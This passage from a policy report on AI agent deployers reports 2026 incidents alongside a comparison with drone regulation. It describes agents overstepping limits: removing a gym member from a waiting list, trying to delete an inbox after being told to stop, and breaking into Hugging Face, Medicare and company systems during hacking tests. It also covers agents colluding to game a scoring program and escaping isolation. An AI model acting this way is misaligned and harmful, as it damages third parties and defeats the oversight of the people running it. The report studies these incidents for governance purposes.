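In the same month, an OpenClaw agent harmed a stranger during an even more ordinary errand, booking a gym class. Andrew Bird, who is head of AI at the Australian technology company Affinda according to Men's Fitness, asked his agent to get him into a popular morning class. It found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes far beyond the normal limit. Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, also asked whether the agent could move him up. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* reports that the agent replied that it had removed another member from the list while testing what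 it could do. Bird asked it to put the person back, but it couldn't.

The removal moved Bird up one place, to third. He had asked whether something was possible, and a human assistant would probably have found out and reported back. The agent had access to the booking system, so the quickest way for it to find out was to try. This was easy because the software didn't stop one member from cancelling another's reservation, as Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports.

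The story depends heavily on Bird's account. Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* reports that it became widely known only in August, when ABC News in Australia covered it, and that Bird had deleted his blog post about it by then. The booking company told ABC that it did not discuss security matters.

ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, responded with advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review their actions, especially where other people or outside services are involved. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks would not have helped much here, since booking a gym class sounds low-risk. Human review would have helped if Bird had read what he was approving.

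Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. Her OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete her emails even though she told it to stop. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system deployers* page lists her as both the deployer and the person harmed. The page's claim that the agent "tried" to delete the emails is more cautious than press reports that she lost her entire inbox. Whether or not the emails were lost, a command to stop is a poor safeguard if the agent can continue anyway.

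### Who could have stopped them

| Case | Who was harmed | A cheap way to prevent it | Could the victim find the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Shambaugh, an outsider | The owner reads posts before they go out | No |
| PocketOS | The company, the rental businesses and their drivers | Railway delays every deletion, or PocketOS keeps the token away from the agent | Yes |
| Gym booking | Another gym member | The booking software lets members cancel only their own places | Probably not, until Bird told his story |
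| Yue's inbox | Yue | The agent can read emails but not delete them | Yue was the owner |

None of these owners was a beginner. Bird and Yue worked in AI, Crane ran a software company, and MJ Rathbun's owner knew how to isolate an agent on a virtual machine. Their experience makes it hard to believe that better training for owners would be enough. The cases don't show that experts are more careless than other people, because experts tend to try new tools first and are more likely to recognise and report what went wrong. Journalists are also drawn to stories like that of an alignment director who loses control of an agent.

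The owners' motives differed more than their expertise. Crane and Yue had a great deal to lose and still failed to prevent the damage, so they needed tighter limits on their agents more than a stronger incentive. Bird lost nothing when his agent removed a stranger from the list, although he was alarmed enough to try to undo the removal. MJ Rathbun's owner also lost little, and let the agent carry on. The threat of paying for the damage might have changed that owner's behaviour, but only if someone could have found them.

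The remedies also differ in reach. When Railway delayed deletions, it protected all its customers, including those who leave powerful tokens unsecured. A similar fix to the booking software would protect every gym that uses it. Shutting down MJ Rathbun stopped only one agent. Matplotlib's rule had kept the agent's code out of the library, as intended, but the project had no control over the agent's blog. GitHub hosted both the discussion and the blog and could have taken the post down, but only after learning of it and deciding that it broke the rules.

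## The largest developers' own agents as a source of harm

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running for their own tests and research broke into the systems of several companies and of the Australian government. Each company had both developed the model and deployed the agent, and each had the security and safety staff that small deployers lack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent system had broken into its live infrastructure over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models its users download. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know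 which model the agents used.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the intrusion, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a test and meant each one to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

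The agents were trying to cheat. Many had impossible tasks, because the software they had to break into could not be breached in the required way. They worked out the hidden text by other means, but expected the scoring program to disqualify them for this, so they looked for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not make the check they were worried about, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents refused to join in, and one wrote that the intrusion was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because the target was outside its task, then continued when a fellow agent told it to go ahead.

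METR's staff and their colleague from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 complete records of agents' work. They couldn't read them all themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine, and that period left out most of the earlier warning signs.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

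OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude broke into real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth in August. An outside company, Irregular, had built all four tests. Each test's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected by mistake.

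In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It did this in four runs, took credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

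An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Each run involved a single agent working for 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It later searched 481 million records, found nothing else as serious, and arranged for METR to investigate. Organisations that test other developers' models face the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

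### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament.

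OpenAI reported the Medicare break-in to an email address for tips from the public. The agency that runs Medicare noticed the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might have been compromised.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government was also considering making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model it developed from causing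 harm.

More cases followed. OpenAI had published 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The last four involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI classed two of them as critical.

### Were the developers careless?

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents knocked out part of the company's research infrastructure. The security team repaired the weaknesses it knew about and the tests resumed, but by 8 July the agents were communicating again. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. One team had information that another needed. Ruth, who runs her swimming club's agent alone, lacks expertise, but she would not have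 to rely on another team to pass on what it had noticed.

OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. When the company later ran an up-to-date version on the records, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Leaving it off was careless by the standard used for small deployers, because a precaution the company already had would probably have protected an outside company.

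The case that OpenAI was careless is weaker for the isolated environment meant to contain the agents. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, which a company can miss even when it takes due care.

No barrier kept Anthropic's agents off the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about access and nobody checked the connection. An OpenClaw owner makes a similar mistake when they assume that strangers cannot reach the agent's control page. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the tests as they ran, or told Claude which systems it was allowed to attack. According to TechSpot, the company called the incidents a "failure of operational security".

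In July, Anthropic thought that Claude had attacked real companies because it mistook them for part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that its models had also been reckless, meaning willing to cause harm to finish a task, and that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI incident, adding stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so their lower rate may not hold on real systems.

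A model's reckless behavior does not excuse a careless deployer, particularly one that also trained the model. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026), which collects scientists' comments for journalists, warned that institutions must not use "The AI went rogue" to avoid responsibility.

### Why developers may hold most of the catastrophic risk

Developers use their strongest models before anyone else can. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The attack also took a long series of difficult steps. In Sandberg and Nelson's risk model, such an attack is more likely to come from a powerful actor.

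A large developer can also run far more agents at once than a hobbyist can. METR found that a group of agents reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A hobbyist could hardly afford to run a similar group. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits just to investigate what the agents had done.

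Thousands of agents run by one developer can fail together, just as thousands of small deployers can if they share a faulty add-on. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, at most 3.5 per cent of OpenAI's agents joined the attack. But they were all working on the same few plans, and many followed instructions from other agents. At Anthropic, where each agent worked alone, the first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The search relied on an AI agent and the runs were hacking tests, so the rate is weak evidence about an agent that books gym classes. Still, this is one of the few cases where both the number of incidents and the number of runs are public.

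Developers' own agents can also be riskier because developers often switch off safeguards to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Customers' agents could still make as many attempts in total if customers ran over a hundred times as many of them on equally hazardous tasks, but few customers give agents impossible hacking tasks.

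None of this proves that a developer's agents will cause a catastrophe. The known damage is mostly stolen credentials, some exposed data and a lot of repair work. For the aggregate-risk formula, the cases show that a developer's yearly chance of a serious intrusion is high, but they don't establish how much harm the worst one could do. A much larger accident is easier to imagine, though, because the agents got into dozens of servers at a company with its own security team. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

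Comparisons with small deployers are also skewed because large developers keep records that they can search. Anthropic found incidents that the victims had not noticed. A small deployer whose agent caused similar incidents might never find out.

The Medicare case applies most readily to small deployers. The agent broke into the portal while researching medical spending, though no one had told it to hack, and a student or a two-person consultancy might well give an agent the same task. The agent was running without the usual safeguards, but an agent built at home on an open-weight model might lack them too.

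### What makes developers easier to govern

Only a handful of companies train the strongest models, so a regulator can identify all of them. These companies can also afford fines and compensation, and California has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. By contrast, Scott Shambaugh could not find the owner of the agent that attacked him, and a typical hobbyist could not have paid for the repairs at Hugging Face.

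Large developers can also halt their own models centrally, which nobody can do for OpenClaw's three million users. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August. OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a central system that can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

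A government can make little use of these advantages if it does not know what has happened, and the companies took very different amounts of time to tell anyone.

| Intrusion (2026) | Agents broke in | Developer found out | Developer told the victim | Developer's role became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
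| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |

Hugging Face caught the intruder itself. People familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to report it. The delay in finding it may be understandable, since the review covered billions of runs, but the delay in reporting it is harder to defend because the portal remained vulnerable while OpenAI knew about the flaw.

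Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act does require developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. OpenAI filed a report under these rules after its agents hijacked a German wiki, but the European Commission would not say when it received the report.

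A pause also depends on the company's own judgement, and OpenAI's managers misjudged the July outage. In September the company wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI has promised to push for international standards on when development should slow down or stop. Until such standards exist, a developer that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors.

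### How long the gap lasts

The largest developers account for most of the catastrophic risk only while others lack models of similar ability. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI predicted that other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, would soon be similarly capable.

Researchers measure the lag of open-weight models by how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight ones do now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same set of tests. He put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

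The research group Epoch AI considered only cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Its longer estimate is more relevant to break-ins, while Raschka's is a better guide to general work such as research and office tasks.

Models of that size need more computing power than most homes have. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on a single gaming graphics card lag behind frontier models by six to twelve months. It warned that the real lag could be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to the tests. The estimate is more than a year old, so it is only a rough guide to the current lag.

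All these figures start from a closed model's public release, which may be months after its developer first runs it. Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous ability in January and releases the model in April. With a lag of three months, anyone could download a comparable model in July. With a lag of six or seven months, that would happen in October or November. If the older estimate for home computers still held, they could run a model with the ability sometime between October and the following April. Others would therefore have at least six months after the first test to prepare, provided the developer tells them in January.

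Much of that preparation consists of fixing software flaws. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had exploited, but everyone who uses the software still has to install the fix. Banks, mail providers and government portals also have to assume that an ordinary request for information may lead an agent to try to get past their security.

Framework maintainers could also help, since OpenAI achieved its hundredfold reduction without changing the model. They could build similar protections into frameworks for open-weight models and switch them on by default. OpenAI's result comes from one kind of test, and a framework for hobbyists may do less well, but even a tenfold reduction would be worth having when there are thousands of careless owners.

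Defenders also need access to capable models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because it contained real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. If every strong model had been closed, the analysis would have been harder unless developers had given trusted defenders special access, as OpenAI later did for Hugging Face.

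OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task turns out to be impossible, and it can send the improved version to all its customers. The developer of an open-weight model has to do this training before releasing the model, because it cannot recall the files after publishing them.

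## Drones: registration, remote identification and casual pilots

Cheap drones let untrained people fly aircraft about a decade before OpenClaw let them run AI agents. A drone's software keeps it level and brings it back if it loses contact with its controller, so someone with no training can buy one and fly it the same day. *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites an estimate of 1.69 million recreational drones and 727,000 commercial ones in the United States at the end of 2022.

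The same software can also fly a drone somewhere its pilot did not choose. On 15 February 2024, a drone weighing about 249 grams hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis and fell 658 feet to the ground. Researchers reconstructed the flight from the drone's radio signals for ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study led by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace. They believe the drone was returning to its pilot automatically when it flew into the tower.

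### What the rules ask of a pilot

To register with the FAA, an owner gives a name and address, pays $5 and marks the drone with the number the agency issues. A drone that weighs 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less is exempt if its owner flies it only for fun.

Hobbyists must also pass a free online safety test. Anyone who gets a question wrong can try again until they get it right, so the test teaches the rules but does not screen anyone out. The ASSURE researchers expect hobbyists to know less than commercial pilots about the rules and about nearby aircraft, mainly because so little training is required of them.

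People who fly drones for work need a licence under a regulation called Part 107, which requires an exam at a test centre. The requirement depends on the purpose of the flight rather than its danger. Someone who films a building site for fun needs only the free test, but needs the licence to film the same site for the builder. Both kinds of pilot must normally stay below 400 feet and keep the drone in sight. Near many airports they also need permission, which an automated system called LAANC can grant up to a height limit that varies by map square.

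Remote ID works like a digital number plate. The drone broadcasts an identifying number and its position, height and speed over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Built-in equipment also broadcasts the pilot's position, while an add-on module broadcasts the take-off point instead. People nearby can pick up the signal on a phone, but only the FAA can match the number to an owner. Pilots without the equipment may fly only in approved areas, such as a model aircraft club's field. The rule has applied to pilots since September 2023, but the FAA did not penalise them until March 2024 because many could not comply in time. Recreational drones light enough to need no registration are also exempt from Remote ID.

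DJI, a Chinese company with about 70 per cent of the world market, introduced geofencing in 2013 as a voluntary safety feature. The drone compares its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones and will not fly into them, as Fortune (2015) described. Geofencing is the only one of these controls that could stop a drone in flight. Pilots take the test before they fly, and Remote ID mostly helps the police find a pilot who has already broken a rule. Fines, which can reach $75,000, also come after the violation.

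European rules depend less on why someone is flying. In the EU, owners must register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more, or if it carries a camera and is not a toy. Pilots of drones above that weight take an online test whether or not they fly for money. Since 2024, most new drones above 250 grams have had to broadcast Remote ID. In January 2026, Britain lowered the weight at which pilots need to take a test from 250 grams to 100 and began requiring Remote ID on most new models above 250 grams. It plans to extend Remote ID to older drones and light camera drones in 2028.

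### The hobbyist who beat the registration rule

In 2012, Congress prohibited the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". Three years later, as drones became popular, the FAA ordered hobbyists to register anyway. Penalties for not registering included up to three years in prison and, according to the National Law Review, fines of up to $250,000. John Taylor, a lawyer who flew model aircraft near Washington, sued the FAA and argued the case himself.

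The FAA replied that the law had always required owners to register their aircraft, and that the agency had merely stopped exempting models. In *Taylor v. Huerta*, Kavanaugh (2017) rejected this argument on behalf of a federal appeals court, because the rule created a new process, fee and penalties for people who had never had to deal with the FAA. Kavanaugh accepted that registration might improve safety, but wrote that only Congress could lift its own prohibition.

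Congress restored the rule that December in its annual defence act. Taylor also challenged Part 107 and lost. In *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Garland (2018) explained that the protection from new rules covered only hobbyists who met five conditions, including following the safety guidelines of a national model aircraft organisation. Congress repealed the protection later that year and required the safety test.

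The 2012 exemption suited people who learned to fly in a club, where more experienced members could correct them, but not someone who bought a drone online and had never met another pilot. Lawmakers could make the same mistake with AI agents if they exempt private users because early hobbyists tend to be skilled. The drone case also shows that an exemption written into law can stop a regulator from acting on a known problem until the legislature amends it.

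### A collision over the Palisades Fire

On 9 January 2025, as the Palisades Fire burned in Los Angeles, Peter Akemann launched a drone from the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane supplied by the government of Quebec, with two crew members on board. The collision made a hole about three by six inches in the left wing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025).

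The plane landed safely. But all firefighting aircraft stopped work for 30 minutes while officials checked for more drones, and the Super Scooper was out of action for four days, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires*. Akemann had a background in technology, having co-founded the company that develops the video game Call of Duty, according to DroneDJ's *Jail time, $156K fine for DJI drone pilot in LA wildfire crash* (2025).

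Akemann broke at least two rules. The FAA had temporarily closed the airspace near the fires to drones, and FLYING's *Pilot of Drone That Grounded Blaze-Battling 'Super Scooper' Pleads Guilty* notes that pilots must generally keep their drones in sight. DroneDJ identifies his drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro, which weighs just under 250 grams, so a hobbyist did not have to register it or broadcast Remote ID. Owners can turn the signal off on drones this light. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reported that Akemann's drone may not have been transmitting, and that the FBI had to look for the pilot by other means. In the EU, he would have had to register even at that weight, because the drone had a camera.

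A weight limit is a reasonable way to judge how badly a drone might hurt someone it falls on, but it is a worse guide to the harm when an aeroplane hits the drone at speed, or when the damage keeps a firefighting plane away from a fire.

DJI's geofencing was still in place that day, and Akemann's lawyers said he had relied on it and it had failed. The cause is not publicly known. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes a passage saying that a drone needs an internet connection before take-off to learn about a new restriction. If Akemann's drone had last updated its map before the fires began, it would have treated the area as open.

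On 13 January, four days after the collision, DJI replaced its geofencing in the US with on-screen warnings that pilots can ignore. The change came too late to have contributed to the crash. It also does not seem to have been a response to the crash, since DJI had introduced the same system in the UK and several EU countries a year earlier (DJI, 2025).

Adam Welsh, DJI's head of public policy, said the company made the change because pilots are responsible for following the rules, no regulator had required geofencing, and firefighters and commercial pilots had lost time waiting for DJI to unlock restricted areas. He added that people with bad intentions would have disabled the feature anyway. That argument is weak for careless pilots, most of whom would not have bothered to disable it. Akemann, for example, expected the software to stop him, if his lawyers' account is true.

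Geofencing had not kept drones away from the Los Angeles fires, though. California's fire agency counted 168 incursions in a few days, all before DJI's change, compared with 125 reports from 2018 through 2024. Officials may have been watching more closely this time. The count also leaves out any drones that geofencing turned back.

Akemann pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour. In September 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and ordered him to pay about $156,000 in restitution and fines, according to KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025). The repairs cost at least $65,169, not counting the lost firefighting time or the effect on crews. The general manager of Quebec's air service told the court that the collision had added "distrust and fear" to the crews' missions, Courthouse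 News reports.

Akemann paid more than twice the repair bill, but a self-interested pilot would also consider the chance of being caught. If only one of the 168 incursions had led to a payment of that size, the average payment would have been about $930 per incursion. Even that may overstate the deterrent, because someone who wants to see a fire may not think about penalties.

### How many flights break the rules

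For years, most evidence about dangerous drone flights came from sightings that pilots of ordinary aircraft reported to the FAA. These reports are unreliable because a pilot has to notice a small object while flying at high speed and guess its height and distance, and nobody knows how many drones pilots miss. Around the three airports that ASSURE studied most closely, the FAA received 28 reports in about ten years. In a year or less, the researchers' sensors detected 1,120 drone flights in the restricted areas around the same airports. Many of those flights were probably harmless, so pilots had no reason to report them. But the reports did not come from the places where drones flew most, although 28 reports are too few to prove much.

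Sensors can find near misses that pilots overlook. Embry-Riddle and a drone-data company compared drone and aircraft tracks from August 2018 to July 2021 and found 24 occasions when a drone came within 500 feet of a piloted aircraft. Most happened within 1.5 miles of a runway's approach or departure zone, according to General Aviation News' *Researchers study near misses between airplanes and drones* (2023). The researchers therefore wanted the no-drone area beyond the riskiest runways extended from about 1 mile to 3.5 miles.

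For the 2025 study, ASSURE's team put Remote ID receivers near airports and heliports, mostly in Indiana and Florida. Of 6,037 flights with a recorded height, 22.4 per cent went above 400 feet. At least 781 reached 500 feet or more (Runway Girl Network, 2025), and the researchers thought these were probably recreational because of the kinds of drone involved. Only 7.8 per cent of the signals came from above 500 feet, so drones spent less of their time at such heights than the number of flights suggests.

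Some of the high flights were legal. AIN's *Drones Flying Too High, FAA-backed Study Finds* (2025) notes that the study could not separate violations from flights with special permission. Licensed pilots are also allowed to fly above 400 feet near a tall structure. But the receivers could detect only drones broadcasting Remote ID, so the study missed pilots who ignored that rule, and they may well ignore others.

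Near airports, the researchers compared flights with the local height limits and with the approvals issued through LAANC:

| Airport | Flights near the airport | Above the local height limit | Matched to an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 53% | Published counts conflict |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 48% | 53% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 26% | 32% |

A flight without a matching LAANC approval was not necessarily illegal, because the FAA also gives permission in other ways. Embry-Riddle, for example, has several permits for flights next to Daytona Beach's airport. The pattern is still worrying, because LAANC approvals were mostly for the edges of the restricted areas, while the drones mostly flew closer to the airports.

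Staying under the height limit does not guarantee safety. On 30 December 2023, a drone hit a sightseeing helicopter carrying three passengers near Daytona Beach, only about 180 to 200 feet above the ground. The helicopter landed safely with about $60,000 of damage. The drone's pilot was reportedly filming for a construction company, not flying as a hobby. The helicopter used a makeshift landing area, and even established heliports do not appear on the charts that drone pilots use, so a careful pilot could easily miss them.

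### Did any of the rules work?

No study isolates the effect of registration, the safety test, Remote ID or geofencing, and earlier research does not answer the question either. *Evaluating LAANC Compliance for sUAS in Controlled Airspace* (Wallace et al., 2020) notes that the FAA expected LAANC to reduce violations by at least 30 per cent, and so prevent 450 safety reports in six months. In the study's sample, only 19 of 271 flights had approval and 34.3 per cent exceeded the legal height, according to General Aviation News (2020). Compliance was poor, but without a comparable count from before LAANC, these figures do not show whether the system helped.

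The studies also do not show a trend. AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* describes earlier research at Daytona Beach in which 6.8 per cent of flights went above 400 feet, compared with 22.4 per cent in the 2025 study. But the two studies covered different places and used different equipment. The earlier receiver detected only DJI drones, while the later ones detected any brand that broadcast Remote ID. These later receivers could not have measured compliance before Remote ID existed.

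DJI's withdrawal of geofencing offers a better test, because the company made the change in different countries at different times. It took effect in Britain, Germany, France and Belgium in January 2024, in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June, and in the United States in January 2025. Researchers with comparable sensors in several of these countries could check whether incursions rose after each change. The ASSURE researchers predict that incursions will rise in the United States, but their data collection ended before the change there. *Analyze Drone Traffic*, an ASSURE follow-up study with work up to December 2025, found that most flights were low, short and close to the pilot, with a significant share above the limits near airports. Its published summary does not compare flights before and after DJI's change.

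### A number plate that few police could read

Remote ID was supposed to help police find pilots, but GAO found in 2024 that state, local and tribal police knew little about it. An officer who picked up a drone's number had to ask one of 25 FAA agents for the owner's name, and usually had an answer within 48 hours. Most flights in the ASSURE study lasted less than five minutes, so a reply two days later can help police fine or educate the owner but not end the flight. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about this said they needed the information immediately. GAO interviewed a small sample that may not represent the whole country, though the shortage of agents affected everyone.

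One cause was that the FAA dropped its proposal for drones to also send their details over the internet, which would have let authorities follow them from anywhere. It left this out of the final rule after strong public opposition and technical problems. Someone now needs a receiver near the drone, and ASSURE found a range of about ten miles at most.

By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users look up drone owners directly, and in March it showed police an application for this at a conference. Two GAO recommendations remained open: one that the Department of Homeland Security plan the release of its own application, and one on live tracking over a network.

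Many drones may not broadcast a Remote ID signal. In April 2025, half of the 415,095 commercial registrations listed Remote ID equipment, as did 31 per cent of the 456,169 recreational ones. These are not compliance rates, because some owners may have stopped flying or fly only in areas approved for drones without Remote ID, and one recreational registration can cover several drones. But they suggest that much of the equipment a rule depends on can still be missing after the rule has been in force for more than a year.

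Between October 2022 and June 2024 the FAA proposed fines for only 27 people, totalling $341,413, an average of about $12,600. Sensors near just three airports recorded 478 flights above the local limits. Even if most of those flights had permission, the chance of a fine for breaking the rules was evidently small.

### Careless and hostile pilots

A flight path alone often does not reveal why someone is flying a drone. ASSURE's receivers tracked one drone as it flew from a fast-food restaurant in Terre Haute over a federal prison and then a county jail. The pilot could have been a smuggler or someone curious about the view.

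AFOSI's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*, from the US Air Force's investigators, describes a man who photographed a space base in California. He had looked up the rules for flying there and discussed ways to hack drones' height limits. He received four months in jail. He would have learned nothing new from a safety test or an on-screen warning, and he might have tried to get around a geofence.

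The test, warnings and geofencing therefore work mainly on careless pilots, as does registration, because an attacker can leave a drone unregistered. Prison sentences may deter some careless pilots and some attackers. To stop a hostile drone in the air, authorities need equipment that can detect and jam or seize it. Only some federal agencies may use such equipment, and only in certain situations, so GAO has asked Congress to consider changing the law for airports.

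Getting careless owners to comply with Remote ID could indirectly help police find hostile pilots. Department of Justice officials hope that it will separate registered drones from those that may have a criminal purpose, but that works only if nearly all harmless drones broadcast. Suppose one flight in 1,000 is hostile and hostile drones never broadcast. If 60 per cent of harmless drones are also silent, only about one silent drone in 600 is hostile, and police would waste most of their time investigating hobbyists. If only 5 per cent of harmless drones are silent, about one silent drone in 51 is hostile.

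### How far drones resemble agents

DJI's position is much like that of the maintainer of a framework such as OpenClaw. With one software update, it changed what a large share of the world's drones would do near an airport, and no regulator had to approve the change. DJI's old geofencing system also had a problem in common with OpenClaw's gateway. Geofencing got in the way of firefighters, much as a safe setting got in the way of people running OpenClaw on rented servers, who opened the gateway as a result.

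People harmed by a drone or an AI agent often cannot tell who is responsible. An identification scheme for agents could repeat the weaknesses of Remote ID if it exempted small deployers or gave victims no quick way to have an owner traced.

But a drone has one pilot, who has to stay within radio range. In the ASSURE study, only 0.5 per cent of drone activity took place more than a nautical mile from the pilot. Police who can see a drone therefore have a fairly small area to search for the pilot. An AI agent's owner may be asleep while it runs, and may be in a different country from both the server and the victim.

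The harm a drone can do is also limited. A careless pilot could bring down an aircraft and kill everyone on board, but the accident would be confined to one place. A drone's battery usually runs out in well under an hour. By contrast, the AI agent MJ Rathbun worked for 59 hours without a break, and a careless owner who gives an agent enough passwords could expose thousands of people to harm in an afternoon.

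The greatest difference between drones and AI agents is that agents can be copied. Someone who wants a hundred drones has to buy a hundred machines, each of which can have its own serial number, but making a hundred agents only requires copying a few files, and the owner can delete the originals and start again under new names. An identification number is therefore much less useful for an agent than for a drone, unless it leads to a person or an account that the owner cannot replace as easily. Investigators in Los Angeles had a broken drone to examine, whereas MJ Rathbun's owner deleted the agent's server and probably the logs with it.

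## Do-it-yourself biology: community norms, kits and DNA orders

Do-it-yourself biology is laboratory work done outside universities, companies and government institutes, often as a hobby. No known outbreak has started with an amateur biologist, but a careless one could in principle harm far more people than a careless drone pilot, because a germ can copy itself and spread beyond the site of an accident.

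Kuiken (2020), who studies the movement at North Carolina State University, dates its first official US meeting to May 2008 and the first US community laboratories to December 2010. A community laboratory works much like a gym. Members pay a monthly fee, take a safety course and share equipment that few of them could afford alone.

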